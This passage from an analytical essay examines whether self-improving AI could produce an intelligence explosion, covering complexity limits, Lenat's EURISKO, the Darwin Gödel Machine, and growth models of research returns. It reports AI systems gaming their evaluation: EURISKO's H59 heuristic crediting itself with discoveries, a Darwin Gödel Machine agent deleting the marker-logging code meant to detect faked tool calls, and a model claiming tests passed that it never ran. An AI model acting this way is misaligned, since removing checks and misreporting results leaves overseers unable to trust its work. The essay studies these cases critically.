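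Typical cases may also be much easier than the worst ones. Satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, is NP-complete. Yet one planning program that Branwen cites solved a case with almost 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time to translate the problem into logic. But cryptographers look for problems whose typical cases are hard, and nobody has proved whether the search for better AI designs is more like planning or codebreaking. People have found many improvements to AI with modest effort, which suggests that finding at least the early ones is not like codebreaking.

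Branwen's third reply is that a powerful agent can use more computing power. How much this helps depends on how fast the work grows with the size of the problem, n. If the work grows as n^2, a millionfold increase in computing lets the agent handle problems 1,000 times larger. If it grows as 2^n, the same increase adds only about 20 to n. Extra computing therefore helps much more when the work grows polynomially than when it grows exponentially. The short program is also poorly placed to use extra computing, since it is supposed to become powerful before it has a data centre.

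The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam, one of the writers Branwen criticizes, argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. (The square root of 2 is about 1.4, which is 70% of 2.) This assumes a fixed budget, and Branwen points out that the AI could do better by copying itself. He adds that progress doesn't have to continue forever to matter, because it could level off far above human ability.

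Branwen's last main reply is that small advantages can compound. Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating was about 2882, and the program Komodo was rated about 3358 in 2016. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. But compounding can be slow. An investor who does 1% better than a rival every year is only 64% ahead after fifty years. The chess example also doesn't show that each improvement makes the next one easier to find, which an intelligence explosion requires.

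Branwen does refute the claim that complexity keeps AI close to human level. He notes that deciding who wins from a given Go position is, in the worst case, at least as hard as any problem in NP, yet programs beat every human player. Aaronson wrote more generally, in an older passage that Branwen quotes, that to defeat humanity, robots would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that people have.

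### Other proposed limits

Yampolskiy's survey lists many more limits, several of which are ceilings. One is the physical limit on how fast matter can compute. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. The largest supercomputers, which weigh many tonnes, manage around 10^18, so this ceiling is much too high to prevent an explosion. Some tasks can also be done perfectly, which leaves no room for improvement. Programs have solved checkers, for example, so no greater intelligence could play it better.

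Yampolskiy also reports the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann's view that machines will solve the problems people can solve, much faster and more reliably, but will still face a theoretical limit on what they can compute. Even if he is right, this would not rule out an intelligence explosion. A machine that did a century of research in a week would transform the world even if it solved only problems that people could eventually have solved.

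Another limit comes from the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Yampolskiy concludes that a universal search over possible minds is hopeless without information to narrow it down. The real world is much more regular than the full range of possible problems, so the theorems don't prevent a program from learning about it. They are a greater difficulty for the short-program thesis, because a program that starts with little knowledge has little to narrow its search with.

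The survey includes a bound by the AI researcher Matt Mahoney on how much a program can gain by rewriting itself. He proved that the algorithmic complexity of the nth version grows no faster than log n. This bound is a form of the objection that programs can't create information, and it has the same weakness.

Yampolskiy also attempts a direct proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem. If it could rewrite itself into a program that solves the problem, the rewriting would be part of a solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all. This is a contradiction, so no such rewrite can exist.

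The proof works only if "can solve" means "can solve eventually". Suppose a program needs 1,000 hours to solve each problem of some kind, but can spend 10 hours finding a rewrite of itself that solves each one in an hour. In Yampolskiy's sense, the program could already solve these problems before the rewrite. But for 1,000 problems, the rewrite cuts the total time from a million hours to 1,010, including the search. An intelligence explosion needs gains like this, and the proof doesn't apply to them.

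Another obstacle on the list is self-understanding. A squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain, and a program's complexity may grow faster than its ability to understand itself. Yampolskiy adds that a program would need all of its memory to simulate itself, leaving none to record the result. This could make radical redesign difficult, but many improvements don't require a complete simulation. An engineer can replace a slow sorting routine without predicting everything the program will do.

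His concern about the build-up of errors seems more serious in practice. A bug that does no immediate damage is hard to detect, and later versions may add more until the program misjudges its successors or breaks down. Designers would have to manage this risk, but he has not proved that they must fail.

### A limit that OpenAI proved

Matrix multiplication shows what a proved limit on improvement looks like. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of n, up to arbitrarily small margins, at which the work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices can grow. It can't be less than 2, because the answer has n^2 entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. By 2024, decades of work since Strassen's method had lowered the best known upper bound on ω to about 2.371. Lower bounds improved much more slowly. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent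 of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, the best ones were only constant multiples of n^2, such as 2.5n^2, which don't rule out an exponent of 2.

In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that ω is at most 9/4 (2.25). Rafael Pass (2026) then gave an independent proof in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* that constructs the algorithm explicitly. Three other researchers showed that this kind of argument could never give an exponent below 9/4, but left open whether a different kind might. On 24 November OpenAI proved that no algorithm can have a lower exponent, so ω is exactly 9/4. Aaronson had not expected proving that ω is greater than 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

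The proof is by contradiction. OpenAI showed that anyone with a faster algorithm could use it to repeatedly compress a type of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the network would become smaller than a minimum that a separate argument establishes. As Maier explains, OpenAI also proved a lower bound for each matrix size. For any n above 1, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions in total, not counting additions.

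For n = 10,000, the schoolbook method uses 10^12 multiplications, and the minimum is 5 × 10^8. No algorithm can therefore reduce the number of multiplications by more than a factor of 2,000, however intelligent its inventor. In theory, the older methods could already achieve most of that reduction. Lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 reduces the count by a factor of 10,000^0.121, or about 3, ignoring constants. An exponent of 2 would have reduced it by another factor of 10, but the result rules that out. Maier adds that the result doesn't change practical computing, because it concerns how operation counts grow, not how long real machines take.

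OpenAI found a similar lower limit on the steps needed for the Fourier transform, a standard way of splitting a signal into its frequencies. The usual method takes about N log N steps for N data points. Aaronson reports that the minimum, for circuits of a standard type, is close to N times the square root of log N. For a million points, the usual method takes about 4.5 times that minimum, again ignoring constants.

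These floors show that even a very clever program can't always find a much faster algorithm for the same task. But the matrix floor applies only to the exact product of two arbitrary matrices, and an AI may be able to avoid much of that work. It could use smaller matrices, fill them mostly with zeros, accept approximate answers, or design chips that perform each multiplication faster. Suppose an AI spends 90% of its time multiplying matrices. If it can't reduce that part, eliminating all its other work would make it only about 1.1 times as fast. If it finds a design that needs a tenth as many matrix products, it becomes more than five times as fast without violating the floor.

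To prove a limit on self-improvement as a whole, a critic would need a lower bound for the goal itself, such as the least computing that any program needs to do AI research better than people. Lower bounds are still weak even for much simpler goals, such as deciding whether all n items in a list are different. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that for problems of this kind, mathematicians could previously prove only that the size of a general logic circuit must grow at least in proportion to n. The matrix paper contains the first stronger bound, n times a power of log n, which two outside mathematicians noticed after publication. That is still very far from an exponential bound, and nobody has defined AI research as exactly as the list problem.

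## Can a program tell an improvement from a mistake?

Without an exact definition of AI research, a program can't prove that a new version of itself would be better at it. It can still make the change, but then it needs something to test the new version on. Critics have argued that the test has to come from the world, and that a program reasoning about its own code doesn't have one. Two programs that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University had this problem decades before anyone argued about it on LessWrong.

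### AM

Lenat's first program, AM, appeared in 1976 and searched for interesting mathematical concepts. It started with some ideas from set theory and 243 heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what to try next. Each concept had a short definition, written in the programming language Lisp, that tested whether something was an example of it. AM made new concepts by editing these definitions. *EURISKO* (1983) gives the example of a "set of sets", whose definition checks that a thing is a set and that all its elements are sets. Replacing "set" with "list" defines a list of lists, and AM could then look for examples of it and make conjectures about them. Other heuristics scored how interesting the results were, and AM used the scores to choose what to work on next.

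AM rediscovered arithmetic and the prime numbers this way. Haase (1987) recalls in *Discovery Systems* that AM, using very simple methods, "seemed to bring the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep". AM then stalled, and no generation of automated mathematicians followed.

Lenat came to think that much of AM's success came from Lisp. Useful mathematical ideas tend to be short expressions in Lisp, so a small blind edit to one often produces another useful idea. As AM went on, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and edits to these rarely produced anything useful. AM had also started with the concept of a multiset, a collection that can contain repeated items. Lenat admits that this makes AM's discovery of arithmetic less significant, because multisets are the natural way to represent the inputs to arithmetic. Lenat had supplied knowledge through his choice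 of notation, as a designer can with Levin search.

Lenat and Brown concluded in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM was finally limited by its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Its existing heuristics suited set theory, and it had no way to write others. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) draws the further lesson from their account that an observer's impression that a program has invented something is poor evidence, because the invention may already be half present in the encoding. A better test is to remove parts of the program and see what it can still do. Nobody did this for AM at the time, which is why the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called the program a methodological failure, although he considered its behaviour a success.

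### EURISKO

Lenat's remedy was to let the program work on its heuristics as it worked on mathematical concepts. His first attempts were terrible because each heuristic had an "if" part and a "then" part, often more than a page of Lisp each, and a random edit to a page of code nearly always breaks it. Over six years he split the heuristics into dozens of small labelled slots, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. Edits then began to produce useful heuristics again. He called the new program EURISKO.

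One of EURISKO's heuristics was to generalise anything that had often succeeded. EURISKO applied this to another heuristic, H12, by replacing an "and" with an "or" in the quick test of whether H12 might be relevant. The new version passed the quick test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against making that replacement in a heuristic's conditions. It then kept records of how well the new rules performed. So EURISKO could tell an improvement from a mistake, at least in a small case, by trying the change.

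But EURISKO's judgement depended on its scoring, which a heuristic could inflate. It gave each heuristic a worth of up to 1,000, and H59, one of the first it wrote, soon reached 999. Lenat eventually found that whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics could edit any code in the program, including any safeguard Lenat might add, so he finally blocked them from editing a small part of it.

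EURISKO did poorly at changing its own machinery. Lenat had stored its control code in an editable form so that the program could improve it, but "this has always resulted in bugs". EURISKO also replaced a slow test of equality throughout its code with a faster one that sometimes gives a different answer. A few of these replacements helped, but most were errors. Lenat compared a large program to a structure in unstable equilibrium, which almost any random push will damage.

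### The fleet tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success came in Traveller, a science-fiction game. In its Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, each player spent a trillion credits on a fleet of warships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat typed in 146 concepts covering the game. EURISKO then designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules, which it checked in further battles. Each ship had about 50 parameters with ten values each, which made some 10^50 possible designs, far too many to try.

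The game's designers had calculated that the best fleet was about 20 giant ships, and most players in 1981 brought something similar. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. It included one tiny ship because nobody could hit a lifeboat in one of the simulations. In a typical battle the fleet lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and destroyed 5. After four exchanges it led by 46 ships to 1. EURISKO won the tournament, the organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 it won again with fast ships that had no armour.

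According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, the program designed the 1981 fleet on principles it had discovered itself, with some help from Lenat. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit. EURISKO ran for 1,300 hours, and about every 12 hours he went through the results, deleting heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. So EURISKO relied partly on Lenat to separate improvements from mistakes.

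The rest of the test was the rulebook, and EURISKO mostly found loopholes in it. For instance, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, and the ship fought on unaffected. Finding loopholes was what the tournament required, but Lenat doubted that much of what EURISKO found applied to real navies.

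He concluded that automated discovery works only where the program can carry out experiments or simulate them, and that a simulator limits what the program can find. A program with a simulator of Newtonian physics might rediscover Newton's laws, but not Einstein's. EURISKO's record in other fields roughly fits this. In microchip design, where it could work out what a proposed device would do, it found useful devices, and about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. In elementary mathematics it found several useful heuristics but no powerful new ones specific to set theory or number theory, perhaps because people had already explored those fields thoroughly.

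*Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a 2013 LessWrong post, proposed a way to test how much the heuristics that changed heuristics contributed to EURISKO's tournament wins. The post suggested that the game might simply be vulnerable to anyone who simulated enough battles on a computer. If ordinary machine learning and genetic programming could also design a winning fleet, EURISKO's self-modification would not be needed to explain its success. Commenters added that Lenat, unlike most players, came to win rather than to role-play, and that automating the dice and bookkeeping was a large advantage in itself. The proposed experiment was a good one, but nobody in the discussion reported running it.

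Lenat never released the code, and some people doubted that EURISKO had accomplished anything. In November 2023, after Lenat's death, White_Flame announced in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that both programs were in a public archive of old Stanford files, along with files related to Traveller. seveno4 has since published *EURISKO*, a version that runs on a revived Lisp system with almost no changes to the original. The code shows that EURISKO was a real program, but neither White_Flame nor seveno4 reports rerunning the fleet design, so Lenat's account is still the main evidence for how the fleets came about.

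### Three objections and a regress

*Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) proposed that LessWrong's programmers rebuild the program, whose code was still missing. The post complained that nobody had seriously tried to confirm Lenat's results, though Haase had built a successor, CYRANO, at MIT in the 1980s. Yudkowsky was glad the code was unpublished. He thought that any self-modifying program even slightly better than earlier ones had a noticeable chance of ending in disaster, and he didn't know how many such steps it would take.

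A commenter called rwallace thought the danger imaginary. The thread wandered into where the onus of proof lay, and into an estimate of 1 in 50,000 for one of rwallace's own fears, but he also had three technical objections to recursive self-improvement:

1. Whether a change is an improvement depends on the world as well as on the program. A program that examines only itself can't distinguish improvements from bugs.
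2. An AI program is already the best work of skilled programmers. To improve on it substantially, the program would have to be at least as clever as they are, so self-improvement can't be how it gets to human level.
3. Every self-modifying system changes its upper layers by relying on lower layers that stay fixed.

The objection about the world drew the most replies. One commenter pointed out that some goals are general and easy to score, such as predicting future observations from past ones. He also suggested that a program could run its successor in a sealed test environment before handing over to it. rwallace agreed that this was promising for many purposes, but not for recursive self-improvement, because version N+1 mainly needs to be good at building version N+2. Testing that requires building and testing N+2, which requires building N+3, and so on without end.

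The commenter proposed testing the new version by proxy. Version N can have N+1 write other programs that are hard for N to write but that N can check. If N+1 does well on these, it will probably also do well at rewriting itself. Version N can also test N+1 on puzzles that N can't solve but whose answers it can verify.

This ends the infinite regress, but only by replacing a guarantee with a correlation. The correlation can fail, as it did with H59, whose score rose to nearly the maximum while it contributed nothing. A successor could also do well on everything N can check and badly on the rest.

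Another reply was that a program could avoid testing altogether. If every component has a precise specification, the program can replace any component with a faster one that provably meets the same specification. rwallace liked this idea and was working on it himself, giving the search for faster indexing algorithms as an example. But he didn't think anyone could write a formal specification for an intuitive user interface, because what is intuitive depends on facts about people. The commenter replied that an AI can learn from its environment, and that nobody expected one to conquer the world by pure thought.

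That is a fair defence of self-improving AI in general, but accepting it means giving up much of the short-program thesis, which is that the program can learn most of what it needs by thinking.

The same commenter believed that EURISKO had improved itself in ways that Lenat could not have managed by hand. rwallace replied that its changes to itself were trivial and that its victories were ordinary machine learning on a formal puzzle. He would call it self-improvement if a program developed a substantial body of code useful for something other than games, but in 2009 nobody could name such a program.

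### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a program that at least comes close. Like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, it rewrites its own code, but it tests each rewrite instead of proving that it will help. The researchers consider such proofs impossible in practice. For example, giving a coding program an extra testing tool sounds like an obvious improvement, but a tool designed for a different setup may confuse the program.

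The system begins with one coding agent, a Python program that sends requests to a large language model and carries out the model's instructions. The agent can run commands and edit files, and its own code is among the files it can edit. Each round goes as follows:

- The system picks a parent from its archive of agents.
- A second language model reads the records of the parent's failures and proposes one new feature.
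- The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, producing a child.
- The system tests the child on a set of programming problems, and adds it to the archive if it works and can still edit code.

The archive keeps agents that score badly, because a poor agent may have a good descendant. The chance that the system picks a given parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + c)

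where s is the share of problems the agent solves and c is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half the problems and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With four children its weight falls to 0.1, which is still twice the weight of a childless agent that solves 20%. The system therefore favours good agents but keeps returning to neglected ones.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software. In a separate run, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The changes were the kind a competent engineer might make. Agents learned to view and edit part of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and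 cost about $22,000.

Zhang and colleagues also did the sort of experiment that Dietterich had found missing from the work on AM. In one comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, even after better agents had been produced. The scores rose at first but soon levelled off. This is evidence that the agents had become better at improving agents, which recursive self-improvement requires. The evidence is weaker than it could be because the comparison run had a smaller budget, about $10,000.

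### What the tests settle

The result contradicts rwallace's claim that a program must match its programmers before it can improve on their work. The first agent failed on 80% of the problems, yet its descendants did as well on SWE-bench as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. Selection makes this possible, because a program can improve steadily even if only one change in ten helps, as long as its tests reliably reject the other nine. A program that can recognise improvements doesn't need to be clever enough to predict them, so this objection depends on the objection about the world.

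But the researchers had deliberately made the first agent simple, which left easy improvements to find. They also kept the language model fixed. Large teams had built that model at great expense, and it provided most of the system's ability. The experiment doesn't show that the agents could have improved it.

The objection about the world holds up better. The Darwin Gödel Machine can separate improvements from bugs only because people supplied hundreds of problems with tests. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves algorithms, also depends on automatic scoring. The code that the agents rewrote is fairly short, but it relies on a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so its success lends little support to the short-program thesis.

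Good tests also have to measure the right thing. In a side experiment, the researchers tried to stop the language model from writing out imaginary tool calls and results instead of using its tools. In one case it reported that all its tests had passed when it hadn't run any. To detect this, they had the agent's code record special markers whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the tool call was made up.

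One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the checker found nothing even though the fault was still there. Another agent scored lower, 1.67 out of 2, but had made real progress. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they saw more cheating when they didn't hide it. Lenat had a similar problem with H59 some forty years earlier, and he also responded by putting code out of the program's reach.

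In the main experiment, the model that proposed new features could see the benchmark's private tests, so it might have put answers into the agents' code. The researchers looked for such answers and found none. Testing the agents in other settings gives better evidence. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score, and memorised answers to SWE-bench problems would not have helped there. With a newer language model, the same agent reached 59.5% on SWE-bench, against 19% for the original agent with that model. These results also come close to meeting rwallace's own standard for self-improvement, if a set of better editing tools and working methods counts as "substantial".

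rwallace was right about the system's fixed layers. The agents could not change the language model, the benchmark, or the procedure that chose parents and maintained the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. Something always stays fixed, if only the hardware, but it isn't obvious why this should limit a program's ability. A processor can run any program that fits in memory even though its instruction set never changes. The experience with H59 and the markers suggests that a fixed layer can even be useful when it contains the scoring.

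The regress remains a practical difficulty. Zhang and colleagues rely on the proxy that the LessWrong commenter suggested. Rewriting an agent is a programming task, so they assume that an agent with a higher programming score will also be better at producing successors. The assumption is only roughly true. In the ancestry of their best SWE-bench agent, the score twice fell from parent to child before reaching new highs, so a program that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded those lower-scoring ancestors.

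A follow-up, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, addresses this by guiding its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). That comes closer to what rwallace said a test should measure, but it costs more. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench problems cost about $350. At that rate, testing ten children of that agent would cost $3,500, and testing ten children of each of those would cost $35,000. A program can stop after a generation or two and estimate the rest, so the regress doesn't make testing impossible.

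Small improvements are hard to detect even without looking at descendants. An agent that solves half of all such problems will typically score between about 43% and 57% on a random sample of 60, by chance. Reducing that uncertainty to half a percentage point either way would take about 10,000 problems and cost nearly $60,000 per agent. A program that improves in large steps can use cheap tests, but once the easy gains are gone and each step is worth a point or less, it has to spend far more to find out whether it has improved. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether their agents would have kept improving in a longer run.

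## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it fade?

A self-improving program might slow down because testing takes a lot of resources or because improvements get harder to find. Feedback speeds it up, because a better program is also better at improving itself. But a simple model of growth shows that feedback alone is not enough for an explosion.

### The growth equation

Let I be a program's ability, and suppose that it grows at the rate

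dI/dt = c × I^k

Here c sets the pace, and k measures how strongly ability feeds back into further improvement. If k is 0, ability has no effect on the pace. Any k above 0 creates a feedback loop, because a more able program improves faster.

Suppose that I starts at 1 and c is 0.1 a year, so that ability at first grows by 10% a year.

| k | Ability after 10 years | Ability after 20 years | Time taken by the first three doublings |
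|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 8.3, 11.7 and 16.6 years |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 6.9 years each |
| 1.5 | 4 | infinite | 5.9, 4.1 and 2.9 years |

With k = 0.5, the yearly gains keep growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last, so the feedback loop fades. With k = 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. With k = 1.5, each doubling takes about 70% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. Ability reaches 100 in year 18 and 400 in year 19.

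For any k above 1, ability in the model becomes infinite after 1/(c × (k − 1)) years. That is 10 years if k is 2, but 100 years if k is 1.1. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord doubts that anyone working on such models expects a real machine's ability to become infinite. They expect the equation to fit for a while, perhaps over a huge range of ability, until some limit it leaves out becomes important.

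Each symbol is hard to measure in practice. Measuring I requires a numerical scale for intelligence, and researchers have not agreed on one. The choice of scale also changes k. If one researcher's scores are the squares of another's, a k of 0.5 becomes 0.75 and a k of 1.5 becomes 1.25. If they are the logarithms of the other's scores, exponential growth becomes a straight line. Growth that reaches infinity in finite time on one of these scales does so on all of them, but reaching infinity can mean little. Ord's example is a scale based on a program's average time between errors, which becomes infinite when its accuracy reaches 100%.

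The constant c covers everything the model holds fixed, including chips, electricity, data and human help. The model uses a single number, k, for the whole future course of research, although k might well fall as the easy improvements run out. The equation also assumes that every gain in ability immediately speeds up research.

### One project or a whole economy

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky mainly argued that a program that rewrote its own algorithms would improve the process that was improving it. Earlier processes had done little of this. Natural selection improved brains for millions of years, but the brains did not redesign natural selection. People used their brains to improve science and technology, but science has hardly changed the brain. Yudkowsky compared the difference to a bond investment, which grows in a straight line if the owner sets the interest aside and exponentially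 if the owner reinvests it.

He concluded that such a program would either "peter out" or go foom, because only an "exactly right law of diminishing returns" would produce anything in between. The equation only partly supports him. It would be a coincidence if k were exactly 1, but if k is 1.1, each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last, and ability grows about a thousandfold before the doubling time halves. People living through it would see something much like ordinary exponential growth.

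Hanson replied that in economic growth, dozens of factors usually speed one another up, and total growth still tends to be exponential. He counted three occasions in the last few million years when the growth rate jumped and stayed high: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He thought one more feedback loop was unlikely to cause another jump unless it was much stronger than everything working against it.

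They also disagreed about how much growth the scenario required. Hanson thought a machine's capability would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude for it to go from unimportant to able to take over the world, and he understood Yudkowsky to mean that this would take about a week. Yudkowsky replied that people might spend some years bringing the AI to a critical point, after which it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it developed advanced nanotechnology, and by more afterwards.

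They disagreed most deeply about where the growth would happen. Yudkowsky expected one project to pull ahead of the world, while Hanson expected improvements to spread through an economy of many projects that copied and traded with one another. Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that his team build computer tools to help them build better tools. By 1968 they could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. They had one of the most promising self-improving tool sets in history, but they lost most of their funding in the early 1970s and never became radically productive. Hanson thought this happened because good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

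Yudkowsky called the comparison "flabbergasting". A computer mouse leaves its user's brain unchanged, whereas his AI would change the system that does the thinking. The difference is real, but it doesn't establish how much faster the AI would improve. According to Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%.

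Even Yudkowsky defended only a qualified version of the short-program thesis. He expected the AI to learn from a small group of programmers and later from a huge pool of online data. If it improved too slowly, it might take over poorly defended computers on the internet.

### Do the returns diminish?

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treated the size of the returns on reinvested intelligence as an open problem. His main evidence that they are large comes from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains had apparently not become ten times harder to evolve. If natural selection kept getting good returns without foresight, an intelligent designer should do at least as well.

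The evidence is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky accepts that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period, which could hide the fact that improvements were getting harder. What is easy for evolution may also be hard for a programmer, and vice versa.

Yudkowsky argued that one AI project would pull ahead if projects couldn't use each other's discoveries, much as early humans left chimpanzees far behind because genes hardly ever cross between species. If projects shared or copied discoveries, those behind could catch up, as countries do. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. Yudkowsky still leaned towards a single winner, mostly because he expected returns so large that a lead of a few days could be decisive. But the rapid progress of open-source chess programs had made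 him take Hanson's view more seriously.

Yudkowsky doubted that any single law describes returns to intelligence. In *The Curve of Capability*, rwallace, who had earlier objected to the plan to rebuild EURISKO, proposed such a law, in which each doubling of resources yields roughly the same gain. In the late 1980s he added half a megabyte of memory to his Amiga, and much later he added 2,048 megabytes to a PC. The upgrades felt about equally useful, because each doubled the machine's memory. Similarly, each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of points to a chess program's rating.

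The obvious exception is human intelligence, since a brain about three times as large took our ancestors from a small niche to mastery of the world. rwallace's explanation is that the ancestral brain was already excellent at perception and movement but lacked symbolic thought, which evolution then added. He sees no such missing piece in AI, because researchers have worked on every promising part of it.

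Even if the rule is correct, an explosion is still possible, because the rule gives the gain per doubling but not how long each doubling takes. Suppose each doubling adds one point of ability. If every doubling takes a year, progress is steady. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, ability passes every level within two years. rwallace argues that doublings stay regular for chips because, although engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, each generation also takes twice as much computing power to design in the same time. This amounts to k = 1 for computing power, but the argument covers only one industry, and AI software may behave differently.

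The first commenter replied that better algorithms can break the curve. In 1977, cryptographers published RSA-129, a 129-digit number, as a factoring challenge. An early estimate was that factoring it would take about 10^15 years, and even with faster computers it should have taken centuries. Researchers did it in 1994 because they had found much better methods. rwallace's own account of the game of Go is similar. Extra computing power did nothing for some of the strongest programs until somebody found a method that could use it.

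### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but denies that it would then keep improving at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He asks for strong evidence of such growth and raises four obstacles to it.

Most importantly, good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up Moore's law, the doubling of transistor numbers every two years, only by spending far more. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first, and AI researchers would face the same problem.

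An explosion is possible even if ideas get harder to find, but research effort must grow fast enough to make up for the difficulty. The chip figures suggest that this can happen. Transistor counts that double every two years double about 21 times in 43 years, while an eighteenfold increase in research effort is only about four doublings. The industry therefore got roughly five doublings of transistors for each doubling of effort. Yudkowsky likewise notes that Intel's research spending grew exponentially, but more slowly than the power of its chips. If the chips could have done all of the research, the available effort would have grown much faster than the industry needed, although they still couldn't have supplied the factories.

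Thorstad's next obstacle is bottlenecks, such as factories. New hardware requires mines, plants, equipment and energy, and an AI is unlikely to make all of these thousands of times faster. If it can't speed up one-tenth of a process, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Physical constraints also matter, since the smallest transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom. These are good reasons to expect growth to slow eventually, but the slowdown could come late. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

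Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. For chess and Go, this result depends on the rating scale. As Ord explains, the scale is logarithmic, and a 400-point lead means ten times better odds of winning. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in rating, but its odds against a fixed opponent improve by almost 80% a year. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. Chess results also can't show how much a better AI speeds up AI research, which is the relevant question.

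Thorstad is most convincing when he criticizes extrapolation. In 1960 researchers fitted an explosive growth curve, with k above 1, to world population. The curve reached infinity in 2026, but near the end of that year the population is a little over eight billion. He makes the same criticism of Chalmers, who supported his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. Turing was somewhat better at design than an average person, and he designed a computer where the average person would have designed nothing important. A single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that the returns stay high through many rounds of self-improvement.

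### Measuring the returns to research

Economists can use data to estimate the returns. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider AI that can do all the work of AI research but has a fixed stock of chips. This is the laboratory loop, so their results don't apply to a short program.

The central quantity is r, the returns to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Software is twice as efficient if it needs half the computing power for the same result. For example, the best image-recognition algorithms of 2017 needed one-eighteenth as much computing power as those of 2012 for the same performance.

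When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The parameter r is the number of further efficiency doublings that come from doubling the researchers. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each doubling comes sooner than the last, and fades if r is below 1, because each doubling takes longer.

Behind this is a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which software efficiency A grows at the rate

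dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers, and δ is the productivity of each. λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does the research on fixed chips, L grows in proportion to A, so A grows at a rate proportional to A^(1+λ−β). This is the growth equation again, with k = 1 + λ − β. The returns r are λ/β, so k is above 1 exactly when r is. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and k is 1.1, so progress accelerates gently.

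Eth and Davidson compared software progress with growth in the number of researchers and found that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts r above 1. A later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adds estimates of the initial speed-up and of how far software could improve. Both papers rely heavily on the same estimates from 2024, so the later one does not independently confirm the value of r.

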